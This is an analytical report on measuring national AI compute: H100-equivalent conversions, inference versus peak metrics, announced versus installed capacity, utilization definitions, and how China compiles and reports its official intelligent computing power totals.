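|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 32,000 | 2.04 | 61,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 15,000 | 4.0 | 119,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 100,000 | 3.35 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 228,000 | 8.0 | 239,000 |
| Total | | about 374,000 | | about 520,000 |

The 400,000 chips are equivalent to 374,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and 520,000 by bandwidth, a difference of 39%. The H20s account for most of the difference, because they make up 4% of the arithmetic total and 23% of the bandwidth total. For a country that had bought mainly H20s, the bandwidth total would be several times the arithmetic total.

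Which total is more useful depends on the work. An AI model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 GB. An H100 can read them about 48 times a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight, so the chip runs at 6.7 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak speed at FP8. An H20, which has faster memory, could generate 57 tokens a second.

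Serving many users at once changes the result, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for every user. The H20 reaches its peak arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. In this simplified case, the H20 produces more tokens in total up to about 44 users, and the H100 produces more beyond that. At full load the H100 is almost seven times faster, which is the ratio of their peak arithmetic speeds. Training also processes many tokens together, so peak arithmetic speed is a much better guide to training capacity than to inference capacity.

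The calculation leaves out the memory that each user's conversation takes up. When conversations are long, this memory is a large part of what the chip has to store and read, so chips with more and faster memory have an advantage.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which takes these limits into account (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks such as programming with little human help. Its unit is Nvidia's GB300, a B300 chip in a rack-scale system.

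An agent's request typically comes with a long history of files, instructions and earlier steps. The chip caches its intermediate results for that history to avoid recomputing them. The index assumes 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A chip's score therefore depends on the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its support for low-precision numbers, as well as its arithmetic speed.

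The scores differ greatly from the ratios of peak speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. If one country had 250,000 H100s and another had 100,000 GB300s, they would be equal in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed, but the second would have about ten times the capacity of the first on the index.

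In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 also has eight times the capacity of an H200, as Darth Sahara notes. Together the two ratios make an H200 worth about three H100s, though Nvidia lists the same peak arithmetic speed for both chips. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, 76% more than the H100, and reads it at 4.8 TB/s, 43% faster. A threefold gain is still possible because the weights of the AI model being run take up a fixed amount of memory, and only the remainder is available for requests. If the weights take 400 GB, for example, a server with eight H100s has 240 GB left and one with eight H200s has 728 GB, about three times as much.

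The links between chips matter too. By Nexithon Technologies' account, a GPU in a 72-chip GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though the silicon is of the same generation. This implies that a B300 in the smaller server is worth about 13 H100s. Its value under each of the measures so far is:

| Basis | One B300 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
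| Dense FP16 or FP8 speed | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| Highest TPP | 3.4 |
| 4-bit speed against the H100's 8-bit speed | 6.8 |
| Inference Performance Index, eight-chip server | about 13 |

Epoch AI then applied the index to its sales data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the two dates, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Darth Sahara gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the inference figure. The range reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type the makers shipped, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different workload.

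Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they made up about 50% of the world's peak compute but 73% of its agentic inference capacity. Per unit of peak compute, they had about 2.7 times the inference capacity of other chips. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, partly because in its model a Vera Rubin chip has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

Actual tests support the direction of these results much better than their size. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against tests of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, a GB300 reached about half the predicted output. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* measured 11,814 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 and 70 on the H200 when each user received 107 tokens a second. The ratio is 169, compared with 8 in the index. The model's size is probably part of the reason. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion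 weights take up 1,400 GB, more than the 1,128 GB of memory in a server of eight H200s, so the older chips have to divide the model among servers over slower links.

A lower speed target gives different ratios. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* used 50 tokens a second per user and measured 8,047 tokens per second per chip for the GB300 and 6,083 for the B300, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.9 in Epoch AI's model. The GB300's output is also unexpectedly lower here than in the test at 107 tokens a second, since a chip can normally produce more in total when it serves each user more slowly. The two results probably come from different software or test dates, which is a reason for caution about using them as conversion rates.

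### Whether to keep a simple peak measure

A major advantage of peak speed is that it stays the same after a chip is sold, whereas software can change the chip's inference capacity by a large factor. AMD's MI355X has a slightly higher peak speed than a B200 at dense FP8, but it produced 41% as many tokens in SemiAnalysis' test. Some of that gap may be due to software. If AMD's programmers closed that part, a national total based on measured output would rise even if the country bought no new chips.

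Equipment outside the chip has a similar effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which adding shared storage for the cache raised an eight-GPU server's output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so the workload may well have been favorable, but even a much smaller gain would complicate an official's estimate of the server's capacity.

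Any inference measure also requires choosing a workload and speed. In results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026, a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 tokens a second with five, a difference of about sixtyfold. Both figures are valid, so two countries could agree on every chip in their inventories and still disagree about which figure to use. If they used peak figures instead, they would only have to agree on precision and sparsity.

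However, a peak measure can miss what people most want to know. For example, H100-equivalents would badly mislead an official estimating how many AI agents a country could run if the country's chips were mostly H20s or mostly GB300s. Chipmakers can also design around any measure based on arithmetic alone, as the US government found with the H20. Nvidia told its investors that when the government began requiring licenses to export the H20 to China in April 2025, it also required them for other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

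The case for peak speed is stronger for a headline national figure, because anyone can check the arithmetic and repeat it later with the same inputs. It is strongest when the question is about training. Dense FP16 is the safest basis, because nearly every AI chip in use has a published figure for it, and the H100's figure can serve as the denominator. The publisher should report total memory and bandwidth alongside it, which adds only two columns to the table of chips. The mixed fleet would be listed as 374,000 H100-equivalents at dense FP16, with about 44 million GB of memory and 1.74 million TB/s of bandwidth. The publisher can add an estimate from the Inference Performance Index if it also states the assumed workload and how many chips are linked in each group.

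## Separating announced, installed and used capacity

Converting chips into H100-equivalents doesn't show whether the chips are in operation or even exist yet. In May 2025 Donald Trump attended the unveiling of plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The National (2025) wrote that the finished campus could hold about 2.5 million GPUs. The trade publication Developing Telecoms noted that the announcement gave no cost or completion date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, 2026, still listed the working capacity of the campus's first large data center as zero. A count of the country's AI chips could therefore include 2.5 million for this campus or none.

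### The stages a chip passes through

A chip goes through about seven stages between being announced and doing useful work, and different evidence is available at each one. The times below are rough.

| Stage | What shows it | Usual time to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or planning document | Months to years, and some projects stop here |
| Ordered | Purchase contract, export license | Months, longer when chips are scarce |
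| Delivered | Chip makers' sales, shipping records | Weeks to six months |
| Installed in a rack | Operator's inventory, inspection | Days, or months if the site is waiting for power |
| Powered and cooled | Electricity use, running cooling equipment | None if a customer is waiting, otherwise up to years |
| Rented or allocated | Contracts, bills, job schedules | Days to months |
| Doing useful arithmetic | Logs of completed work | |

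Installed capacity normally means chips that have reached the fifth stage. A chip in a rack without power can't do any work yet, so it is better to count it as delivered rather than installed.

The gaps overlap because builders work on the site while the chips are on order. Construction is often the slower of the two. At Stargate UAE, workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, and Epoch AI expected them to open 18 months later, in December 2026, with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents. It expects the full gigawatt, about 2 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028. A similar data center in the emirate of Ajman is more than a year late. In China, construction usually takes two to three years, according to 郭 (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* ("Making 500 AI computing centers useful and profitable"). The fastest case 郭 mentions, a prefabricated center in Wuhu, took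 nine months.

Chip supply can also delay a project. Reported export agreements would let either Oracle or the Emirati company G42 buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for Stargate UAE. The first two buildings, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would need between 100,000 and 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about a year's allowance.

Outside evidence also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly complete, and the December 2026 opening date is a projection from that image. In May 2026, Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026) relayed an Emirati announcement about the same 200 megawatts, at least six months before the projected opening.

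Sales figures show that a chip has left its maker, but not where it is or whether anyone has switched it on. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, chip makers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, of which about 2.5 million were in the 13 large US data centers the hub tracked. The rest may have been in use elsewhere, but a sales total can't confirm that. If installation takes three to six months, as considered earlier, a fifth to two-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was not yet running at the end of 2025.

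Even calling a cluster "operational" requires a threshold. In its database of large clusters, Epoch AI counts a cluster as existing once more than 80% of its GPUs are available. Epoch normally dates the cluster from the first confirmation that it was running, which may come a few months after it started.

Many published growth figures mix the stages. 赛格大道 (2026) wrote in *全国500座智算中心* ("500 AI computing centers nationwide") that Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, had about 12.5 GW of data center capacity in operation or planned by June 2026. The article called this a more than tenfold expansion from the 1.2 GW online in 2025. Because the 12.5 GW includes planned capacity, the comparison doesn't show how much Ulanqab has built.

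### What "utilization" measures

The term "utilization" refers to at least four different measures of how much installed chip capacity is used.

Beijing's city government uses the broadest definition of data center utilization. The glossary to one of its data center policies defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, also called the racking rate. This figure is easy to collect, but a rack counts as used once it has equipment in it, even if nobody has switched the equipment on.

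The second measure is the share of chip-hours that customers have rented or that the owner has allocated to its own teams. One chip available for one hour is one chip-hour, so 1,000 chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year. This measure shows demand, but a customer may reserve chips and leave them idle.

A third measure is the share of time that a chip is busy. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running a program, however little of the chip the program uses. The H100 in the earlier example, generating text for one user at 0.3% of its peak speed, would count as busy 100% of the time.

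Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) is the rate of operations that go into training a model, divided by the chips' peak rate. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, surveyed practice for its 2025 report on putting AI computing centers to use, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. It found that MFU is generally low and that 40–50% counts as good. Even at a good MFU, a data center therefore leaves half or more of its chips' peak capacity unused.

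In *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* ("China's compute glut is a false problem", 2026), the news site Guancha lists five measures: the racking rate, the load on each GPU, the share of machines switched on, the training throughput left after delays and breakdowns, and the share of capacity that produces orders and cash.

One data center can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a center has filled 90 of its 100 racks, and one company has rented every chip for a year. The company runs jobs half the time, and the jobs reach 30% of peak speed. The center's manager can truthfully report utilization of 90%, 100%, 50% or 30%, although the chips do 15% of the arithmetic they could.

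According to 郭, Chinese clusters with 10,000 or more chips have generally filled over 70% of their racks, but their server utilization ranges from 25% to 40%. A new building can have the opposite pattern, with a few racks full of busy chips and the rest of the hall empty.

An empty rack also differs from an idle chip because it contains no compute. If a ministry's total already covers only installed chips, multiplying it by the racking rate would subtract the empty racks a second time.

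### From 100,000 announced chips to working capacity

For example, 100,000 announced H100s would provide 98.9 EFLOPS at dense FP16. The table shows this capacity at each stage a year or two after the announcement, assuming the center has few customers.

| Stage | Share of previous stage | Chips | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | | 100,000 | 98.9 |
| Ordered | 80% | 80,000 | 79.1 |
| Delivered | 75% | 60,000 | 59.3 |
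| Installed, with power and cooling | 80% | 48,000 | 47.5 |
| Rented or allocated | 36.8% | 17,700 | 17.5 |
| Running a job | 80% | 14,100 | 14.0 |
| Useful arithmetic | 40% of peak | | 5.6 |

The rates for ordering, delivery and running a job are assumptions. The 80% installation rate comes from applying a three-month delay to the world's chips at the end of 2025. The 36.8% is a Chinese figure for the share of chip-hours used in 2025, and the last rate is the lower end of the range CAICT considers good.

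The center ends up with 5.6 EFLOPS, less than 6% of the announced figure. A large cloud company with the same chips might install all of them, allocate 95%, run jobs on those 95% of the time and reach 45% of peak. It would then get 40 EFLOPS, about seven times as much.

Multiplying rates like this works only if each one is a share of the row above. An MFU figure usually covers a whole training run, including the time chips spend waiting for one another. Multiplying it by the share of time the chips are busy within the run would count that waiting twice, so the table instead uses the share of time that a job is running.

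Which row to publish depends on the purpose. Installed capacity, 47.5 EFLOPS here, is the best headline figure because it measures what the owner could use without buying anything. That matters most for export controls or a treaty, since a government could put idle chips to work in days or weeks. A ministry deciding whether to subsidize another data center needs the rented row. The last row reflects engineering quality as much as national capacity, and a software update can raise it.

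### Idle AI computing centers in China

Chinese local governments have built many AI computing centers in the past few years. Buyers issued 458 tenders for such centers in 2024, and even one county in Shandong had planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. Reports of centers standing idle have become common. 赛格大道 attributes the problem to mismatched targets, because officials judge local projects by investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies that rent compute care about the price of a chip-hour and the cost of running their models.

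CAICT's researchers acknowledged in November 2025 that use varied widely between centers and that those led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms, in particular, needed to deliver more value. They gave no national idle rate. The successes they described included a county-level center in Lichuan that was over 80% full three months after it went online, and one in Ningbo with over 80% of its compute in use since January 2023. CAICT picked these as good examples, so they are weak evidence about the average center, and it didn't define "full" or "in use."

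The industry ministry's own figure is much higher. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports that officials at a July 2026 press conference put the national racking rate at 71.4% for the end of June. This rate measures only how full the racks are, and it covers computing facilities of every kind, including ordinary data centers with no AI chips.

The most quoted utilization figure is 36.8%. According to 赛格大道, CAICT counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI compute available in China in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. In October and November 2026, 郭 and the state newspaper Economic Daily, in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), both presented this percentage as the current utilization of all of China's AI compute and concluded that over 60% was idle.

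The 36.8% most likely describes centers that rent out compute, and leaves out much of what large technology companies run for themselves. The 3.8 billion chip-hours are too few to cover the whole country. A chip that is available all year provides 8,760 chip-hours, so 3.8 billion is the output of about 434,000 chips. CAICT's November report cites an estimate that China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator chips in 2024 alone, and puts the national total at 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025. The 434,000 chips would come to 429 EFLOPS, just over half of that total, if they were all as fast as an H100, and to about 139 EFLOPS, or 18%, if they were Huawei 910Bs.

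Two other estimates put utilization at about 30%. One comes from the research institute of the server maker Inspur, but the news reports that quote it do not clearly define utilization. The other comes from Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, who multiplied a center's rated compute by 0.6 for how fast its GPUs run and by 0.5 for how fully loaded they are. *警惕算力泡沫* ("Beware the compute bubble"; 科技四少, 2026) explains the formula.

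The three estimates measure different things, although 科技四少 treats them as independent sources that confirm one another. CAICT's ratio measures only hours, while Zhang's also includes speed. Zhang's average of 0.6 for speed is higher than the 40–50% that CAICT considers good, so it probably isn't MFU. Using CAICT's range instead would give Zhang a result of 20–25%.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
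|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry, in 周 and 唐 | 71.4% in use | Racks in all computing facilities, June 2026 |
| CAICT, in 赛格大道 | 36.8% used | Chip-hours, probably for part of the national stock, 2025 |
| Tencent Cloud, in 科技四少 | 30% | Load multiplied by efficiency |
| 郭, centers with around 1,000 chips | 60–85% at the best, 25–45% at most state-owned and western ones | "Utilization," not defined |
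| JPMorgan, in Guancha | Up to 80% idle | Data centers of all kinds |

Guancha criticized the JPMorgan figure for lumping together ordinary hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI centers. But it accepted that some local AI centers were idle, and cited the newspaper Science and Technology Daily on one with about 1,000 chips in a western city. Less than half its racks were full and its installed servers were less than 30% used, so the center was using under 15% of the capacity it had room for. 科技四少 gives the same numbers without naming a city, so it is probably describing the same center.

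Comparisons with other countries are weaker still. 郭 contrasts China's 36.8% with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centers. Vacancy is the share of space or power that nobody has leased, and a fully leased building can contain idle chips or no chips at all. The nearest Chinese equivalent would be the 28.6% of racks that are not in use.

### Whether demand has caught up

Demand for AI computing has grown greatly since local governments planned these centers. China's AI services processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026). Token counts are a loose guide to chip use, because newer chips and better software produce far more tokens per hour.

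The large companies are using nearly all their chips. 赛格大道 reports that Alibaba's chief executive told investors almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle, and 科技四少 puts use at leading platforms at 90–95%. Economic Daily wrote in November 2026 that one leading AI developer had stopped taking new subscribers because it had nearly run out of compute.

There is much less evidence that this demand has reached the local centers. Economic Daily still named local state-owned platforms, traditional data centers and smaller operators as the main owners of idle compute. Many of their chips are hard to use. 郭 writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more business than they can handle, while most centers with lesser brands stand idle because customers would have to adapt their models to chips with little supporting software. Distance also matters for some services, since a signal from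 parts of the west can take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Economic Daily describes a center whose staff didn't know the software well and where use stayed low for a long time. After the supplier sent engineers to tune the system, utilization rose above 80% within months, so the earlier low use didn't mean the capacity was useless.

Claims of a national shortage need the same care as claims of a glut. 郭 puts China's demand for 2026 at 2,576.5 EFLOPS and finds a gap of about 17% between that and the 2,185 EFLOPS available in June. But 赵's *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (2026) reports the same figure as a forecast of China's 2026 capacity by International Data Corp and Inspur. If 郭's figure is that forecast, the gap is the capacity expected to be built in the second half of the year, rather than a shortage. China had passed the forecast by the end of September,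 when the official total was 2,592 EFLOPS (新华网, *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%*, 2026).

With capacity growing that fast, the 36.8% from 2025 may be well above or below the present rate. A new chip-hour figure that separated local centers from the large companies would help answer the question more than any percentage now in circulation.

### A ranking that counted plans as chips

The impossibly large totals that Voronoi gave for the United States and the United Arab Emirates also appear in a 2025 ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas data center company. The United States came first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the Emirates second with 23.1 million. Saudi Arabia had 7.2 million, and China was seventh with 400,000. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) reported the ranking to newspaper readers in the Gulf.

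The Emirati figure alone is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that estimate as just over 15 million H100 equivalents. The figures for the top ten countries add up to about 79 million, more than five times the world estimate.

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* names Epoch AI's cluster database as its main source but doesn't state whether it counts planned clusters. The database includes planned clusters, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that a status field marks them. TRG took 746 clusters from the database. The version Epoch AI prepared for analysis, which leaves out planned clusters, rumors and likely duplicates, has only 482.

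Staff at the US Federal Reserve used the same database but separated existing capacity from planned capacity, so their figures can be used to test the ranking. The table converts the figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* from FP16 speed into millions of H100-equivalents and groups the ranking's ten countries by region.

| Region | Existing, July 2025 | Including plans to 2030 | TRG's ranking |
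|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| European Union | 0.09 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| China | 0.36 | Not given | 0.4 |
| Rest of the world | 0.2 | 32.7 | 36.7 |

Outside China, the ranking's figures are close to the totals only when those totals include planned clusters, so its figures almost certainly include them too. The match is weakest for the rest of the world. Differences in dates, precision and the handling of doubtful entries probably explain the gap, since existing capacity there was only 0.2 million.

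China's figure, by contrast, matches existing clusters. TRG thus compared what the Emirates might have by about 2030 with the part of China's existing stock that Epoch AI had found, probably 10–20% of the total. When Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, counted only existing clusters in the database, China came second. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information on its projects, and they warned readers not to treat the planned totals for other countries as a forecast.

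Epoch AI's method for planned clusters also explains why the ranking lists only about one chip for every 123 H100-equivalents in the Emirates. When Epoch AI knows a future cluster's power supply but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the cluster's speed from the power. For clusters several years away, it assumes that the arithmetic chips can do per watt will grow by a factor of 1.26 each year. Such an entry can add millions of H100-equivalents to a country's total without adding to its chip count. The Emirates' listed power was 6.4 GW, and the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could account for most of it.

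Voronoi added errors when it charted the same figures. China's 628,000 chips came to only 400,000 H100-equivalents, which Voronoi attributed to older processors. That ratio is plausible for real chips, but in the chart's text Voronoi did not question the Emirates' ratio of 123 to one.

Voronoi also described the total of 79 million H100-equivalents as "about 79 exaflops." At dense FP16, 79 million H100s do about 78,000 exaflops, roughly a thousand times the stated figure. About 80,000 H100s could do 79 exaflops, and xAI's Colossus 1 data center has several times that many H100-equivalents. Voronoi then put the electricity needed at around 55 GW, which is 79 million times the H100's rated 700 watts, but the power capacities in TRG's ranking add up to about 35 GW.

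## How China counts and reports its computing power

TRG's ranking gave China 400,000 H100-equivalents because it included only the clusters that Epoch AI had found. The Chinese government's total for the end of 2025 comes to about 1.6 million. Officials announce a new total every quarter, and government researchers have published enough about the methods to explain some of the numbers.

### What the units mean

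Chinese statistics divide computing power into three kinds by the type of machine that supplies it. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), an annual white paper from the industry ministry's research academy, defines "basic" computing power as the capacity of ordinary servers with CPUs. "Intelligent" computing power (智能算力) is the capacity of servers with GPUs or other accelerators for training and running AI models. The third kind is supercomputing, which CAICT estimates mainly from the Top500 and a Chinese list of the 100 fastest machines.

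Intelligent computing power is the closest official equivalent of AI compute, but it is easy to confuse with the total for all three kinds of computing power. The ministry put that total at 280 EFLOPS as of the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025).

The "standard rack" is a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, whatever the size of the cabinet. A current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so it counts as about 50 standard racks. The 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025 come to about 34 gigawatts, a total that includes ordinary data centers as well as AI ones.

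### Who collects the numbers

Two government bodies publish totals. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications and data centers, announces a figure about three weeks after each quarter ends. The National Data Administration, an agency founded in 2023 to promote the use of data, gives figures in speeches and an annual report. CAICT keeps its own statistics on the capacity of data centers and AI computing centers.

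The data agency also runs a yearly survey, whose rules it issued in January 2025 as *全国数据资源统计调查制度* ("National data resources statistical survey system"). The survey is mostly about data, such as how many terabytes an organization stores and sells, but four of its forms include a line for computing capacity. One form is for state-owned companies under the central government, one is for banks, one is for national and key laboratories, and one is for software and data services companies that have annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan and spend at least a tenth of it on data technology. Respondents must report on the previous calendar year by the end of February, and the law requires them to answer truthfully.

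On the computing line, each organization enters a single number in TFLOPS for all the capacity it has built, adding CPUs and GPUs together. The instructions don't specify a precision, so a company with 1,000 H100s could enter either 67,000 or 989,000 TFLOPS and still comply.

A second line records the share of "intelligent computing servers," which state-owned companies calculate from the number of servers, and banks and data companies from the servers' storage space. Neither share shows how much of the TFLOPS figure comes from AI chips. One automatic check on the state-owned companies' form requires the capacity in TFLOPS to be at least as large as the percentage of intelligent servers, although the two quantities are unrelated.

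The survey also has gaps in coverage. Companies outside the software industry that run their own data centers fill in a form that has no line for computing power. A local AI computing center with few customers could fall below the revenue threshold, so the survey may miss some of the idle centers described earlier. Laboratories report rented capacity separately from their own. Adding the two would count the rented chips twice if the cloud company had also reported them. Chinese statistics law forbids officials from releasing anything that identifies a single respondent, so outsiders can't check the returns.

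The headline total for 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, can't have come from this survey, because a vice minister announced it on January 21, 2026, more than five weeks before the survey's deadline, as Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported. In June the data agency published the same number in its annual report, which 高 (2026) summarized in *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. The report probably repeats the January figure and doesn't confirm it independently.

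### Two totals for one year

CAICT's older reports give two totals for China's computing power each year. One covers what is in data centers and AI computing centers. For the other, CAICT starts from sales of servers:

> computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped that year × average speed of a server shipped that year)

The shipment data comes from market research firms, including International Data Corp (IDC). The formula counts every server as working from the year it ships and drops it after six years. CAICT adds supercomputers separately and converts everything to FP32.

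The totals for 2021 come from CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), and those for 2023 from CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025).

| Year | In facilities (EFLOPS) | From shipments (EFLOPS) | Facilities as a share of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 202 | 69% |
| 2022 | 180 | 302 | 60% |
| 2023 | 230 | 435 | 53% |

The same publication gives two figures for China's computing power in 2023, 230 EFLOPS for data centers and 435 EFLOPS based on server shipments. The server counts don't fit the explanation that many shipped servers were outside the data centers CAICT covers or not yet installed. China's data centers had over 25 million servers in use in 2023, more than the roughly 23 million shipped in the previous six years, yet their reported computing power was only about half the shipment-based figure.

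The difference seems to lie almost entirely in the AI servers. In CAICT's shipment data, an ordinary server averages 6.4 TFLOPS. At that speed, 25 million servers would supply about 160 of the 230 EFLOPS in facilities, leaving about 70 for AI. In the shipment data, AI servers total 289.4 EFLOPS. There were only about 1.14 million of them, so most could be missing from the facilities count without changing the number of servers much. They could also have been included at a much lower speed per server.

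CAICT has since stopped using the facilities figure in its index of provinces, partly because of data availability. By the shipment method, China had 39% of the world's intelligent computing power in 2022 and the United States had 31%. A year later China had 33% and the United States 43%. In a count of large AI systems in March 2025, Pilz and colleagues put the American share at about 75%.

### From 90 EFLOPS to 788 in six months

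China planned to reach 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by the end of 2025, with 35% of it (105 EFLOPS) being intelligent computing power. In August 2025 a vice minister announced that intelligent computing power had reached 788 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). That is almost nine times the ministry's figure for six months earlier and more than seven times the year-end goal.

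The new figure is close to the estimates in a different series, published by IDC and Inspur. Their estimate for 2024, as reported by the journalist 谷, was 725.3 EFLOPS, about eight times the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS for the same year. The ninefold rise in half a year does not reflect a ninefold increase in installed chips.

Part of the gap comes from differences in numerical precision. CAICT labels the 230 EFLOPS for 2023 as FP32, and the ministry's 280 for 2024 appears to continue that series. The data agency labels the new figures FP16. IDC's figure is presumably also FP16, since CAICT calls that the mainstream measure for AI servers.

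Whether precision could explain the whole gap depends on how the ministry converted AI chips to FP32. If it halved their FP16 speed, 725.3 EFLOPS would become about 363, still four times 90. If it used the ordinary FP32 speed on the datasheet, the result would depend on the chips, because an H100 is about 15 times slower in ordinary FP32 than in FP16, but an H20 is only about 3.4 times slower. A stock of only H100s would come to 49 EFLOPS and one of only H20s to about 216, so some mixture of the two would give 90.

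CAICT's shipment figures are evidence that numerical precision doesn't explain the whole gap between IDC's figure and the ministry's. CAICT reports 289.4 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for 2023, already in FP32, which is more than three times the ministry's figure for a year later. IDC's 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024 was an increase of 74.1%, which implies about 417 for 2023. That is only 1.44 times CAICT's figure, even though IDC's is probably in FP16. If IDC and CAICT are counting roughly the same servers, CAICT's conversion to FP32 accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the eightfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of 5.6.

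That remainder could be AI servers missing from the facilities count, or the ministry could be using a much harsher conversion than its own academy. The published figures fit both explanations, and both may well be partly true. In either case, a growth curve through 90 and 788 would be misleading. Anyone who needs a growth rate across the break can use IDC's series up to 2024 and the ministry's from June 2025, and state that the source changes.

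### The current series

The ministry's figures since the change are in the table below. They come from Huanqiu, Xinhua, Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026), and 周 and 赵. The September 2025 figure is calculated from the 146% growth the ministry reported a year later.

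| End of | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | H100-equivalents at dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 million |

The data agency's FP16 label makes this conversion possible for December 2025 and March 2026, when the two bodies published the same totals. Assuming the same precision for the other dates is reasonable. Some speeds may still be quoted with sparsity, which would halve the H100-equivalents for the chips affected.

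China also reports the number of clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips, which rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 by June 2026. Together the 52 clusters have at least 520,000 chips. If those were all Huawei 910Bs, they would supply about 166 EFLOPS, or 8% of the national total. The clusters may be far larger than the minimum, so the count is of little use for checking the national total.

### Did capacity really double in late 2025?

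Between June and December 2025, China's official total rose by 802 EFLOPS, slightly more than the whole stock it had reported in June. To add that much, operators would have needed about 811,000 H100s or a million Huawei 910Cs. With slower chips, they would have needed 2.5 million 910Bs or 5.4 million H20s.

CAICT cited an estimate that buyers bought about 2.7 million AI chips in 2024, or roughly 1.35 million per half-year. To supply 802 EFLOPS, that many chips would need to average 594 TFLOPS each, nearly twice the speed of a 910B and four times that of an H20. Buyers may have bought more or faster chips than in 2024, and operators could have switched on chips delivered before June. A real increase of this size is therefore possible, but it would have required a sharp change from the year before.

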